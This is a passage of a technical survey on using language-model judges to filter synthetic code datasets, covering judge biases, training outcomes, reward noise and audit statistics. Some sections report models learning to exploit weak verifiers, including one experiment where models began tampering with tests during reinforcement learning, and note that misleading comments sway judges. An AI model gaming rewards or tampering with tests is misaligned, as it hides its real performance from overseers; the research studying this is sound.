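In the 2025 study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo changed many of its verdicts after rewrites as minor as turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop or swapping two independent statements. GPT-3.5-turbo was even less stable, rejecting 46% of the rewritten Java functions and 54% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because the researchers had selected functions that the models accepted the first time, and the models probably accepted some of them by luck.

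Asking the judge to write test cases before deciding helped only partly. For Gemini on Python, it reduced the effect of misleading task descriptions from 11–13 percentage points to about 3. The "correct code" comment still raised the false-accept rate by 7 points, down from 12 with the original prompt. Writing tests also raised the false-reject rate on unchanged code from 20% to 36%, while the false-accept rate fell only from 37% to 30%.

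Removing comments from the judge's copy of the code is a simpler precaution. It should reduce accuracy only slightly, since the judges in *CodeJudgeBench* lost about one percentage point without comments. But the comments would remain in the dataset, so a builder would need to check them separately.

Information about where the code came from can have a similar effect. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges to choose the better of two answers and added short notes saying, for example, that one was a refined version or came from a well-known model. The notes shifted choices towards the favoured answer, which raised accuracy when that answer was correct and lowered it when it wasn't. The largest change for a GPT-based judge came from a note about formatting and trivia, which cut its accuracy at comparing unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. A filter can avoid this problem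 by showing the judge only the instruction and the code.

### Whether judges favour their own code

A model that judges its own code may recognise and prefer its own style. Crupi and colleagues found almost no sign of this, but the effect seemed stronger when judges compared pairs of solutions.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models compare their own solutions to programming problems with those of seven others. The problems came from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. Models that solved more problems also preferred their own solutions more often, but this was mostly justified because their solutions were better. When a judge's own solution was wrong and the other was right, larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B still chose their own roughly 50% to 75% of the time. Reasoning before the verdict lowered this share.

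The difficulty of the problem could explain this apparent favouritism. If a judge's own solution is wrong, the problem is probably hard for it, so it might prefer a wrong solution from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong solution with another model's wrong solution to the same problem.

Roytburg and colleagues found that most of the judges' apparent favouritism towards their own wrong code disappeared when compared with how they rated other models' wrong code. On MBPP+, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong solutions an average probability of 37.8% of being the better one, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong solutions. Seven of the 11 judges had a statistically significant preference for their own code, ranging from 1 to 10 points, and the other four had almost none.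 Each estimate is based on only 45 to 147 problems. After this correction, chain of thought had inconsistent effects, and it seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

These experiments used pairs, so the size of the effect could differ for a Yes-or-No filter. They suggest that using one model as both generator and judge is risky mainly because the judge struggles with the same problems as the generator, and less because it favours its own code. A replacement judge should therefore be able to solve more of the problems, since a different model with the same weaknesses would remove only the favouritism, which is the smaller part of the risk.

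## What happens to models trained on filtered code

The purpose of filtering a dataset is to train a better model, so the most direct test of a filter is to train a model on the data it keeps. Genetic-Instruct never tested training without its judge, but other teams have compared models trained on differently filtered code. Most used supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce the solutions in a dataset. Others used reinforcement learning, in which the verdict on each new solution becomes the reward.

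### Four training sets from OpenCodeInstruct

The most relevant experiment is in OpenCodeInstruct, where every pair came with ten generated tests and three judge scores from 1 to 5, for how well the solution met the requirements, whether its logic was correct, and how it handled unusual inputs. Ahmad and colleagues selected four sets of 500,000 pairs and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on each. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with many more tests.

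| Training set | Generated tests passed | Average judge score | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 72.4% | 4.42 | 82.9% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Failed all generated tests | 0% | 4.22 | 80.0% | 75.3% | 80.1% | 69.8% |
| Passed all generated tests | 100% | 4.53 | 83.1% | 78.4% | 81.4% | 70.4% |
| Judge score of 5.0 | 77.4% | 5.0 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 82.3% | 71.4% |

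The model trained on top-scoring pairs did best on every benchmark, although its training data passed only slightly more of the tests than randomly chosen data. Selecting pairs that passed every test barely helped. A model trained on half a million solutions that had failed every test scored less than three points lower on HumanEval than the one trained on random pairs.

These differences are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the judge's 1.9-point lead over random choice is about three problems, and a single score has a standard error of about three points. The four sets rank in the same order on all four benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the "+" versions largely reuse the same problems, so this is closer to two confirmations than four. The paper reports no repeated training runs. Some scores, such as 83.1%, don't correspond to a whole number of problems out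 of 164 and may be averages, but the paper doesn't specify what was averaged.

### Why the judged set may have won

One possible explanation is that many of the generated tests were wrong. In the sample from *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* described earlier, about half of the solutions that failed model-written tests passed tests written by junior programmers. If the same is true here, about half of the "failed" set was correct code. That would explain why training on it did so little damage, and why filtering by tests gained almost nothing, since the filter would have discarded many good pairs.

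But faulty tests explain only why the test filter was weak. The judge's lead could come from correctness only if the judge were also more accurate than the tests, and nobody checked either against an independent label. Measured by the tests, the judge was a poor filter, because going from 72.4% to 77.4% raises the odds of correctness by a factor of only 1.3, about the same as GPT-4-turbo's acceptance ratio on Python functions. The true factor could be higher, since errors in the tests would hide some of the improvement.

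Ahmad and colleagues suggest that filtering by tests increases correctness but reduces diversity, because it removes unusual questions whose solutions are fine but hard to run. The judge doesn't need to run the code, so it can keep these questions. The test filter may well have removed whole kinds of task, such as programs that need files or a network connection. The number of pairs can't explain the difference, since all four sets are the same size.

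The judge may also have selected for something other than correctness. Its prompt reserves the top score for logic that is "completely correct and optimally structured" and for robust handling of all edge cases. Such solutions would be tidier and more thorough than average, and a model could benefit from imitating them even if the share of correct code stayed the same. If the main benefit were better handling of edge cases, the gain should be larger on the benchmarks with extra tests. The gain was 2.7 points on HumanEval+ and 1.9 on HumanEval, but 1.3 on both versions of MBPP, so the results give this explanation little support.

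Another possibility is that the judge favoured easy problems. This could even raise scores on HumanEval and MBPP, which consist of short exercises. Ahmad and colleagues also tested their final models on two harder benchmarks, the contest problems of LiveCodeBench and the multi-library tasks of BigCodeBench, but they don't report scores on either for these four sets. The table would therefore not show any harm from losing hard problems.

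Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote the solutions and the tests and gave the scores, and the model being trained was a smaller Qwen model. The judge may have favored solutions that Qwen models are likely to write, and these may be easier for another Qwen model to learn from. Repeating the experiment with a judge and a trained model from other families would test this.

The experiment is good evidence that selecting by judge score can help, and can help more than selecting by unreliable tests. It doesn't show that the gain came from removing wrong code. The judge also used a strict cutoff on a detailed scale, so a Yes-or-No filter might select quite different pairs.

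### When filtering removes the hard problems

Meta's strict filter for correctness and style lowered Llama 3's benchmark scores, which Meta's team blamed mainly on the loss of challenging prompts. The team then revised some of the hardest answers and described the results as optimal, but it published no scores for any of these versions.

The results may differ from OpenCodeInstruct's partly because of dataset size. Ahmad and colleagues brought every set to 500,000 pairs, whereas filtering a fixed collection shrinks it. Meta's explanation is plausible, but without figures it's impossible to tell how much of the drop came from losing harder examples and how much from having less data. The style criterion could also have removed good examples that a correctness criterion alone would have kept.

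*OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran et al., 2025) reports results for a similar problem, using tests instead of a judge. The dataset, also from NVIDIA, contains solutions to programming contest problems by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, along with its reasoning. The researchers ran up to 50 tests on each solution to problems from CodeContests, a collection that includes test suites. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on all the solutions, only the correct ones, or an equal number of incorrect ones.

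| Training set | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Correct only | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Incorrect only | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

Models trained on incorrect solutions scored more than five points higher on LiveCodeBench than models trained on correct ones. On CodeContests, their scores were nearly the same.

Difficulty probably explains this result. DeepSeek-R1 makes most of its mistakes on hard problems, so the incorrect solutions came from harder problems than the correct ones. Learning to reason about hard problems apparently helped more than the wrong answers hurt. The comparison with the unfiltered set doesn't isolate the effect of wrong solutions either, because that set is about three times as large.

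The data would allow a better comparison. The CodeContests part has about 13,000 problems, averaging about 34 solutions each, so many problems must have both correct and incorrect solutions. Training one model on a correct solution to each of these problems, and another on an incorrect solution to each, would remove the differences in difficulty and size.

The result may also hold only for data with long reasoning. A response that ends in a wrong program can still contain pages of sound analysis, such as a correct reading of the problem and a sensible choice of algorithm. Genetic-Instruct pairs each instruction with a short program, so a wrong response in a dataset like this contains much less correct material to learn from.

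### Replacing wrong solutions instead of dropping problems

Dataset builders can keep hard problems in the training data by generating several solutions to each one and keeping the best. *X-Coder* (2026) used this approach for synthetic contest problems. Verifying 200,000 samples took 1.6 million solutions with reasoning, about eight per sample, and 24 million test runs, about 15 per solution. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 53.4% on LiveCodeBench after training on 64,000 verified solutions, compared with 47.0% after training on 64,000 unverified ones.

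This gain of 6.4 points is the clearest sign in these experiments that correct solutions make better supervised training data. The two sets are the same size, and choosing among solutions should favour easy problems much less than dropping failures does. It may still favour them somewhat, because a problem has no correct solution to keep if all eight attempts fail. Part of the gain may also come from better instructions, if verification removed badly posed tasks. *X-Coder* describes training on unverified solutions as an alternative that requires fewer resources.

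In OpenCodeInstruct, by contrast, each question had one solution, so rejecting the solution also removed the question. Ahmad and colleagues point to this difference when discussing why their test filter helped so little. It suggests that a pipeline with a judge filter could ask the generator for another solution after a No, before discarding the instruction. As with Meta's revisions, though, each new attempt gives the judge another chance to accept wrong code.

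Filtering can also improve a model's first attempt without enabling it to solve many more problems. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) trains a model on its own solutions in two stages to make its attempts at a problem more varied. Removing incorrect solutions before the second stage raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and DS-1000, a set of data science tasks. The share solved in at least one of many attempts changed little, with a clear gain only on DS-1000. The paper notes that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of incorrect solutions at a fixed amount of training.

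None of these experiments directly controls the share of wrong code. Feng and colleagues controlled the share of wrong eigenvalues, but a slightly wrong eigenvalue is a different kind of error from a bug. For code, researchers could use problems with reliable tests to build training sets of equal size, with the same instructions, in which 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the solutions are wrong. They could choose the wrong solutions at random in one version and only from those that a judge accepted in another. Comparing the two would show whether the errors a judge misses are more harmful than ordinary ones.

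### Random errors in reinforcement learning

Researchers have run this kind of controlled experiment more often in reinforcement learning, where they can corrupt the reward on purpose. Many of these studies use a method called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions and the verifier gives each one a reward. Training then compares each reward r with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

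Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every solution in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and tested it on 90 others. They used correct test results as rewards, then corrupted 10% of them in several ways, then replaced the tests with a language model. The table shows the average share of tests that the model's solutions passed, minus small deductions for missing code blocks.

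| Reward during training | Runs | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct test results | 4 | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| 10% of groups reversed | 6 | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| 10% of solutions reversed | 2 | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| 10% of single test results reversed | 2 | 85.4% | 85.2% |
| Judge: Qwen3 30B | 1 | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| Judge: Qwen3 4B | 1 | 70.4% | 65.2% |

The model scored 48.7% before training, so it learned a great deal even from corrupted rewards. Reversing whole groups lowered scores the least. The average of two late scores stayed within one point of the clean result with up to 20% of groups reversed, and within about two points at 30%, although the uncertainty is large enough that the actual losses could be bigger. At 40%, the best score fell by eight points.

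A model can tolerate this because the noise is random and redrawn each time, so the incorrect updates cancel out. Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so with 10% noise the model still gets 80% of the correct signal on average.

Reversing individual solutions lowered scores more, by about two to four points. This is closer to how a judge makes mistakes, since it can misread one solution and assess the others correctly. But a judge that misunderstands an instruction may get the whole group wrong, probably every time the problem comes up. Plesner and colleagues note that their random noise doesn't represent such persistent errors.

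### A language model as the source of rewards

In the last two rows of the table, real judges read the code and the tests and predicted whether each test would pass. This is easier than a judge filter's task, because the tests already contain the expected outputs.

With the 30-billion-parameter judge, the model ended up close to the one trained on real test results. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, the model's score peaked early and then fell, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but a smaller share of the 4B judge's Yes verdicts was right, so false accepts are a more likely cause of the decline than false rejects. The evidence is limited, because there was only one run per judge, and each judge assessed a different model's solutions as training went on. A judge's Yes verdicts also become less reliable when the model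 writes more wrong code, so the 4B judge's lower share of correct Yes verdicts could partly result from the poor training.

*Checking the Checkers*, the review of 58 studies mentioned earlier, describes one study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the trained model worse than it had been at the start, while judges with 92% or more improved it. The review also describes cases where better accuracy helped little, including a far more accurate maths verifier that improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

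Results with Qwen models need some caution, because a Qwen model that does well with noisy rewards may not have learned much from them. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a maths benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the benchmark.

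### Comparing false accepts with false rejects

Rad and colleagues compared the two errors most directly for code. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with random errors in the rewards, and averaged five runs for each setting. In two of the settings, the acceptance rate of correct code minus that of wrong code (J) was 0.3.

| False-accept rate | False-reject rate | J | Accuracy on new problems |
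|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |

The model started at 12.8% and gained 3.2 points when trained with false rejects and 1.8 points when trained with false accepts. Rad and colleagues conclude that false accepts are more harmful at the same J.

Their equations suggest that this depends on how good the model already is. At a given accuracy, learning speed is proportional to J / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When the model solves 12.8% of problems, the verifier that only makes false rejects rewards about 4% of solutions, and σ is 0.19. The verifier that only makes false accepts rewards about 74%, and σ is 0.44. Learning should therefore be more than twice as fast with false rejects, although the difference would be smaller in practice because each group had only eight solutions.

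For example, suppose one of eight solutions is correct. With a false-reject rate of 70%, the model usually learns nothing from the group, but any reward it gets is for the correct solution. With a false-accept rate of 70%, about five wrong solutions get the same reward as the correct one, so the reward does little to distinguish it.

If seven of the eight solutions are correct, false rejects do more harm. They penalize about five correct solutions along with the wrong one, while a verifier that makes only false accepts either gives no training signal or penalizes only the wrong solution. By this formula, false rejects become the more harmful error once the model solves more than half of the problems. Rad and colleagues instead support their conclusion with a long-run result that errors shrink faster without false rejects, but that result supports the opposite conclusion.

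Plesner and colleagues also varied the false-reject and false-accept rates separately, but their design can't separate the effects of the two errors. A false reject made a whole group fail and a false accept made a whole group pass, so in both cases all the rewards in the group were equal and the model learned nothing from that group. Swapping the two rates should therefore make no difference to how well the model learns to write correct code.

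*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which trained models on maths and contest programming, tested more realistic errors. To create false rejects, the researchers added problems whose tests they couldn't verify or whose official solution failed, and the model stopped improving early. They suggest that it had stopped using correct algorithms on the faulty problems and then no longer had them for new problems that needed the same ideas. To create false accepts, they added problems with weak tests that let wrong solutions pass, and accuracy on the evaluation set dropped suddenly.

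This supports the view that false accepts are the greater risk, but the experiment doesn't compare the two kinds of error fairly. It doesn't match the error rates of the two conditions, and the added problems could differ in difficulty and style as well as test quality.

False rejects also harm training. *Checking the Checkers* reports an audit of 226,000 maths answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Repairing these errors raised the trained model's average score from 51.8% to 54.5%. This is one of the few results that isolate the effect of naturally occurring false rejects, though a checker that fails on notation makes different mistakes from a judge that reports nonexistent bugs.

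### Errors that the model can learn to repeat

Random verifier errors are a mild case because the model can't cause them. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, accuracy reached about 86% with a correct verifier, 64% with one that rewarded "Certainly", and less than 1% with one that rewarded "python".

The same study also tried a verifier that accepted answers close to the right number. The false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, after which almost every answer earned a reward and the model had no useful signal to learn from. Accuracy stopped improving but didn't collapse. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides. This is probably because the model could earn more reward under the one-sided verifier by aiming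 slightly away from the correct answer.

A judge that shares the generator's blind spots probably makes errors that resemble the model's own misconceptions. *Checking the Checkers* describes a maths experiment in which the answer key contained wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. Performance fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. The model always got worse as the number of wrong answers increased, but without any sudden collapse.

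Natural errors in code tests did little harm in Zhang's study, described earlier. But the weak tests raised training rewards by 8.4 points without a matching gain in ability, so anyone judging the model by its rewards alone would have overestimated it.

GRPO compares solutions within a group, which helps explain why the weak tests did so little damage. When a correct and a wrong solution both pass, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. Training can favour wrong solutions only if every rewarded solution in a group is wrong. For the main model, all the rewarded solutions failed the larger test suite in about 12% of the groups with any reward, and only around half of such failures were real bugs.

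The average could still hide worse performance on particular kinds of problem. Zhang looked separately at the new problems whose usual tests were known to accept wrong code. The model trained with thorough tests did 1.6 points better on these, and there was almost no difference on the rest. This fits the earlier argument that errors matter within families of problems. However, five problems account for most of the gap, and it did not clearly appear in two other models. All three models were small, so a larger model, or one trained for longer, might exploit weak tests that these did not.

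### Why supervised training may respond differently

A false reject removes a correct solution from a filtered dataset, so the model doesn't learn from it. In reinforcement learning, a false reject can make the model less likely to write a correct solution, because a No lowers a solution's probability whenever another solution in its group gets a Yes.

False accepts affect supervised training and reinforcement learning differently. In supervised training, the number of wrong examples is fixed once the filter has run. In reinforcement learning, the model can produce more and more of whatever the verifier wrongly rewards, so a low false-accept rate can rise to nearly 100%. Random mistakes average out in reinforcement learning, though, because the model keeps writing new solutions and getting new verdicts on them. A supervised model sees the same wrong examples on every pass through the data,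 and the OpenCodeInstruct models made three passes.

The error rates that Rad and colleagues tested show how much this can matter. Suppose a builder used the same two verifiers to filter solutions of which 12.8% are correct. The verifier that makes only false rejects would keep just 4% of the solutions, all of them correct. The one that makes only false accepts would keep 74%, of which only 17% would be correct. In reinforcement learning, the models trained with these verifiers differed by only 1.4 points, but models trained on the two filtered datasets might differ by more.

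Supervised training teaches a model to reproduce a solution word by word, so a program with one bug still gives it mostly correct lines to learn from. This could be why models trained on the "failed" set in OpenCodeInstruct or the incorrect solutions in OpenCodeReasoning were still fairly good, though faulty tests and harder problems are at least as likely to be the reason. Reinforcement learning gives one reward to the whole solution, so rewarding a buggy program reinforces the bug along with the correct code around it.

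When a judge filter rejects correct solutions, the main harm is probably that it changes which problems remain in the training data, as Meta found with its challenging prompts. The harm from accepting wrong solutions probably depends on whether they share a mistake. No experiment described here tests this directly for supervised training on code.

Errors in supervised data can also affect reinforcement learning, which many developers run after supervised training. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which six models first learned from examples written by another model. Only 1.2% of these examples contained cheating, such as tampering with the tests. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without the earlier examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their real performance only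 levelled off.

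## Checking a filter with execution and audits

A builder can label a sample of the judge's verdicts to find out how many wrong solutions the filter let through, which the trained model's benchmark scores don't show. Running some of the code before training can also correct some of the judge's mistakes.

### Running the code that the judge wants to fix

Jin and Chen's longest prompt asks for a repair, and their filter uses that repair to test the verdict. Suppose a judge rejects a working function that finds the largest number in a list, and its "repaired" version returns the same number as the original for every list. The complaint was then unfounded, and the verdict should have been Yes.

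The filter does not change the judge's Yes answers. If the judge answers No and supplies a repair, a script runs the original code and the repair on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description. The test results determine the final verdict.

| Original code | Proposed repair | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Yes, because the repair was unnecessary |
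| Passes | Fails | Yes, because the repair broke working code |
| Fails | Passes | No, because the repair fixed a real fault |
| Fails | Fails | The judge sees the failed tests and tries again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, the original No stands |

In the last case, the extra tests may be wrong, so the script uses the benchmark's tests instead. The table below shows the five judges' average error rates before and after filtering.

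| Benchmark | False-reject rate | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

The false-accept rate rose in 12 of the 15 combinations of judge and benchmark, by at most 2.5 points. The filter can only change a No to a Yes, so it can add false accepts but not remove them. Gemini's rate still fell on two benchmarks, which suggests that the before and after figures come from separate runs and that changes of about a point mean little.

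The drop in false rejects is much too large to be noise. Unlike most of the prompt changes described earlier, running the code also improves discrimination, because it adds information that the judge didn't have. On HumanEval, d′ calculated from the average rates rises from about 1.7 to 2.7.

The main limitation is that the filter uses the benchmark's own tests, which a synthetic dataset lacks. A builder who had those tests would hardly need a judge, since the reference solutions should pass them anyway. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the filter would work with only generated tests.

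Part of the method would still work without expected outputs, because comparing the original program with the judge's repair requires only inputs. If the two programs return the same results on a thousand varied inputs, the builder can overturn the judge's No. If they differ, the builder can't tell which is right, and the No should probably stand. Overturning a No could turn a correct rejection into a false accept if the judge complained about an imaginary fault and copied a real one into its repair. Jin and Chen didn't test this reduced version.

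### Generated tests as a second opinion

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) distinguishes two ways of generating tests. A model can write both the inputs and the expected outputs, or write only the inputs and let a trusted reference solution compute the outputs. The second way works well for contest problems. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues used their best model to produce tests for 95% of the problems, and these tests caught 93% of the wrong solutions. But this method needs a trusted solution, and a synthetic pair contains only the solution being checked, which would pass any test computed from its own outputs.

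The builder is then left with expected outputs that a model wrote, which are often wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) cites earlier work that often found 34% to 62% of generated tests invalid. Some newer models do better. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), the failure rate was 13.4% for GPT-5.4 but 65.3% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Wrong expected outputs made up 15.6% of the failures, and many of the others had causes such as placeholder tests.

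Even a low error rate in the tests matters if a solution has to pass all of them. If each of ten assertions has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, correct code would pass all ten only 60% of the time. If the builder required eight passes out of ten, correct code would qualify 99% of the time, but so would some code that fails on one or two unusual inputs.

More tests can make up for unreliable ones when the builder has several solutions to choose from. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, generated many test suites per problem and picked the solution that passed the most. With suites from a small model trained to write them, this raised Llama 3 8B's score on HumanEval+ from 53.6% to 72.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 83.0% to 86.4%. Extra suites helped most on hard problems. A faulty suite that every candidate fails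 does no harm here because it doesn't change which candidate comes first, but in a filter that sees one solution at a time, it counts against correct code.

A filter can also combine tests with a judge. The table assumes that 70% of the solutions are correct and that the judge and the tests make independent errors.

| Rule | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Acceptance ratio | Yield | Purity |
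|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 20% | 10% | 4.5 | 69% | 91% |
| Tests only | 15% | 30% | 4.7 | 54% | 92% |
| Both must accept | 3% | 37% | 21 | 45% | 98% |
| Either may accept | 32% | 3% | 3.0 | 78% | 88% |

A builder who can easily generate more data would keep only pairs that pass both checks. Another option is to keep pairs that pass both, drop those that fail both, and check the rest more carefully, for instance with a stronger judge. In this example, the two checks disagree on about a third of the pairs.

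Errors are more plausibly independent between tests and a judge than between two judges, because the tests run the code. They are not independent if the model that wrote the tests misread the instruction in the same way as the judge. Using a different model to write the tests should help, and so should hiding the solution from it. *Consistency Meets Verification* warns that tests written from existing code tend to match what the code does instead of what it should do.

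*R2E-Gym* (2025) checks patches to software projects with agents that write and run tests and with a 14-billion-parameter judge trained to answer YES or NO. The judge's score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so a builder can require a higher score for patches with few tests. Tests shouldn't automatically overrule the judge, though. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, models trained on judge-picked solutions matched or outperformed models trained on test-picked solutions in some settings.

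### A threshold with a guarantee

A judge's score also lets a builder choose a threshold that limits the share of wrong code in the dataset. Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate, and it equals one minus the purity. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, developed such a method for models that write code:

1. The model writes a solution to each problem in a calibration set, where tests can establish which solutions are correct.
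2. Each solution gets a confidence score. By default this is the average log-probability that the model gave to the words it wrote.
3. The method looks for the lowest threshold at which an upper confidence limit on the false discovery rate stays below the chosen target.
4. For new problems, the system returns only solutions that score above the threshold and otherwise answers "I don't know".

If the new problems resemble the calibration problems, the false discovery rate will stay below the limit with a chosen probability, which was 90% in the experiments. If no threshold meets the target, the method reports the lowest limit it can support. The table shows average results for GPT-4o.

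| Dataset | Target | Wrong before selection | Wrong after selection | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |

On APPS, the method roughly halved the share of wrong solutions but discarded two thirds of the data. On HumanEval, the solutions already met the target, yet the method kept only 16% of them, probably because the benchmark's 164 problems were too few to establish with confidence that a lower threshold was safe.

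For these figures, a solution counted as correct if it gave the right output on at least 65% of inputs, so even a function that fails on a third of them could qualify. The researchers generated the tests by running reference solutions on many automatically varied inputs, a technique known as fuzzing.

A dataset builder would need such labels only for the calibration set, and could replace the confidence score with the judge's probability of Yes. The calibration pairs should be a random sample of the builder's own data, since the guarantee might not carry over from benchmark problems to synthetic ones. With a fixed threshold, if 59 randomly chosen accepted pairs are all correct, the builder can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the accepted pairs are wrong, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Picking the best of several thresholds requires a wider margin, which Jeong and colleagues build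 into their method.

### Disagreement among sampled programs

It's possible to detect some errors without labels or expected outputs. If two programs for the same task return different outputs for the same input, at least one must be wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a measurement. For a given task, let E be the chance that a sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input, and let I, the incoherence, be the chance that two sampled programs disagree. Two programs can disagree only if the first or the second is wrong, so

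I ≤ 2E.

When two programs for the same task give different outputs on an input, at least one is wrong, so the error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. Researchers tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, sampling ten programs per task and running them on 1,000 inputs. Disagreement revealed 66% of the tasks with errors on HumanEval and 69% on MBPP, and it flagged no task where all the programs were right.

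Agreement is much weaker evidence. On MBPP tasks where all ten programs agreed, the average error was still 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%. If every program looks for a substring instead of a subsequence, they will all agree on the wrong answer. The inequality also gives only a loose lower limit on error. Average incoherence on MBPP was 12%, which implies an average error of at least 6%, but the actual average was 30%.

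Sampling more programs per task detects more of the tasks with errors, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, sampling two programs per task detected 40% of them, ten detected 72%, and fifty detected 81%. Generating the programs cost $1.76, $8.81 and $43.95 respectively. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81% at almost no extra cost, because the programs varied more.

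The absence of false alarms has limited value for a filter, because a disagreement shows that some program for the task is wrong but not which one. Dropping every task with a disagreement would discard many correct solutions. The theory also assumes that each input has one right output. If an instruction asks for any two numbers that add up to ten, two correct programs may return different numbers. Disagreement is probably most useful for choosing which instruction-solution pairs to examine more closely, including those with ambiguous instructions.

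### Auditing a finished filter

To learn a filter's real error rates, people have to label some of the pairs it judged. The builder should sample accepted pairs to estimate how many bugs got through, and separately sample rejected pairs to estimate how much good code was lost. The labelers shouldn't see the filter's verdicts. They can run tests but should also read the code, because weak tests may pass wrong code, as Crupi and colleagues found.

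Take Filter A from earlier, which accepted 4,500 of 10,000 pairs. Suppose an audit of 200 accepted and 200 rejected pairs finds 187 correct ones in the first group and 102 in the second. Each result needs an interval to show how far chance could have moved it. For x successes in n cases, the Wilson 95% interval is

[x + 1.92 ± 1.96 √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84).

The filter's purity, the share of accepted pairs that are correct, is 93.5%, with an interval from 89% to 96%. Among the rejected pairs, 51% are correct, with an interval from 44% to 58%. Labelling 1,000 accepted pairs instead of 200 would narrow the purity interval to about 92% to 95%.

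To get the two error rates, the builder has to scale each sample up to the size of its group. The filter kept about 4,500 × 187/200 = 4,208 correct pairs and rejected about 5,500 × 102/200 = 2,805, so the false-reject rate is 2,805 out of 7,013, or 40%. The same calculation for wrong pairs gives a false-accept rate of 9.8%. Without scaling, the false-reject rate would be 102 out of 289, or 35%, because the audit covered a larger share of the accepted pairs than of the rejected ones.

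Small audits leave considerable uncertainty even when the results look very good. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether reports of security flaws matched known vulnerabilities. Two security researchers labelled 50 reports without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts, and it agreed with them on 48 (96%, with a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 99%).

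The false-accept and false-reject rates are more informative than the overall agreement. Only about 13% of the 912 reports in the study matched a known vulnerability, so the sample of 50 probably contained fewer than ten matches, and a judge that rejected every report would have agreed with the researchers more than 80% of the time. Both disagreements were false rejects, so the false-reject rate could be 20% or more. Liu and Böhme also checked every report that the judge accepted and found only one false accept among more than 120, which is stronger evidence about false accepts than the sample of 50.

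### Correcting the accepted share

Once a builder knows the judge's error rates, they can estimate how much of a new batch is correct without labelling it. The share that the judge accepts, q, is a poor estimate by itself, because it includes some wrong code and leaves out some correct code. But q is the yield, and solving the earlier yield formula for the base rate gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − r − a).

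If the judge accepts 45% of a batch and has a false-accept rate of 10% and a false-reject rate of 40%, then p = 0.35 / 0.50 = 70%. These are Filter A's figures, and the result matches its base rate. The accepted share was 25 points below that base rate. With these error rates, the accepted share underestimates the share of correct code when more than 20% of the code is correct, and overestimates it when less than 20% is.

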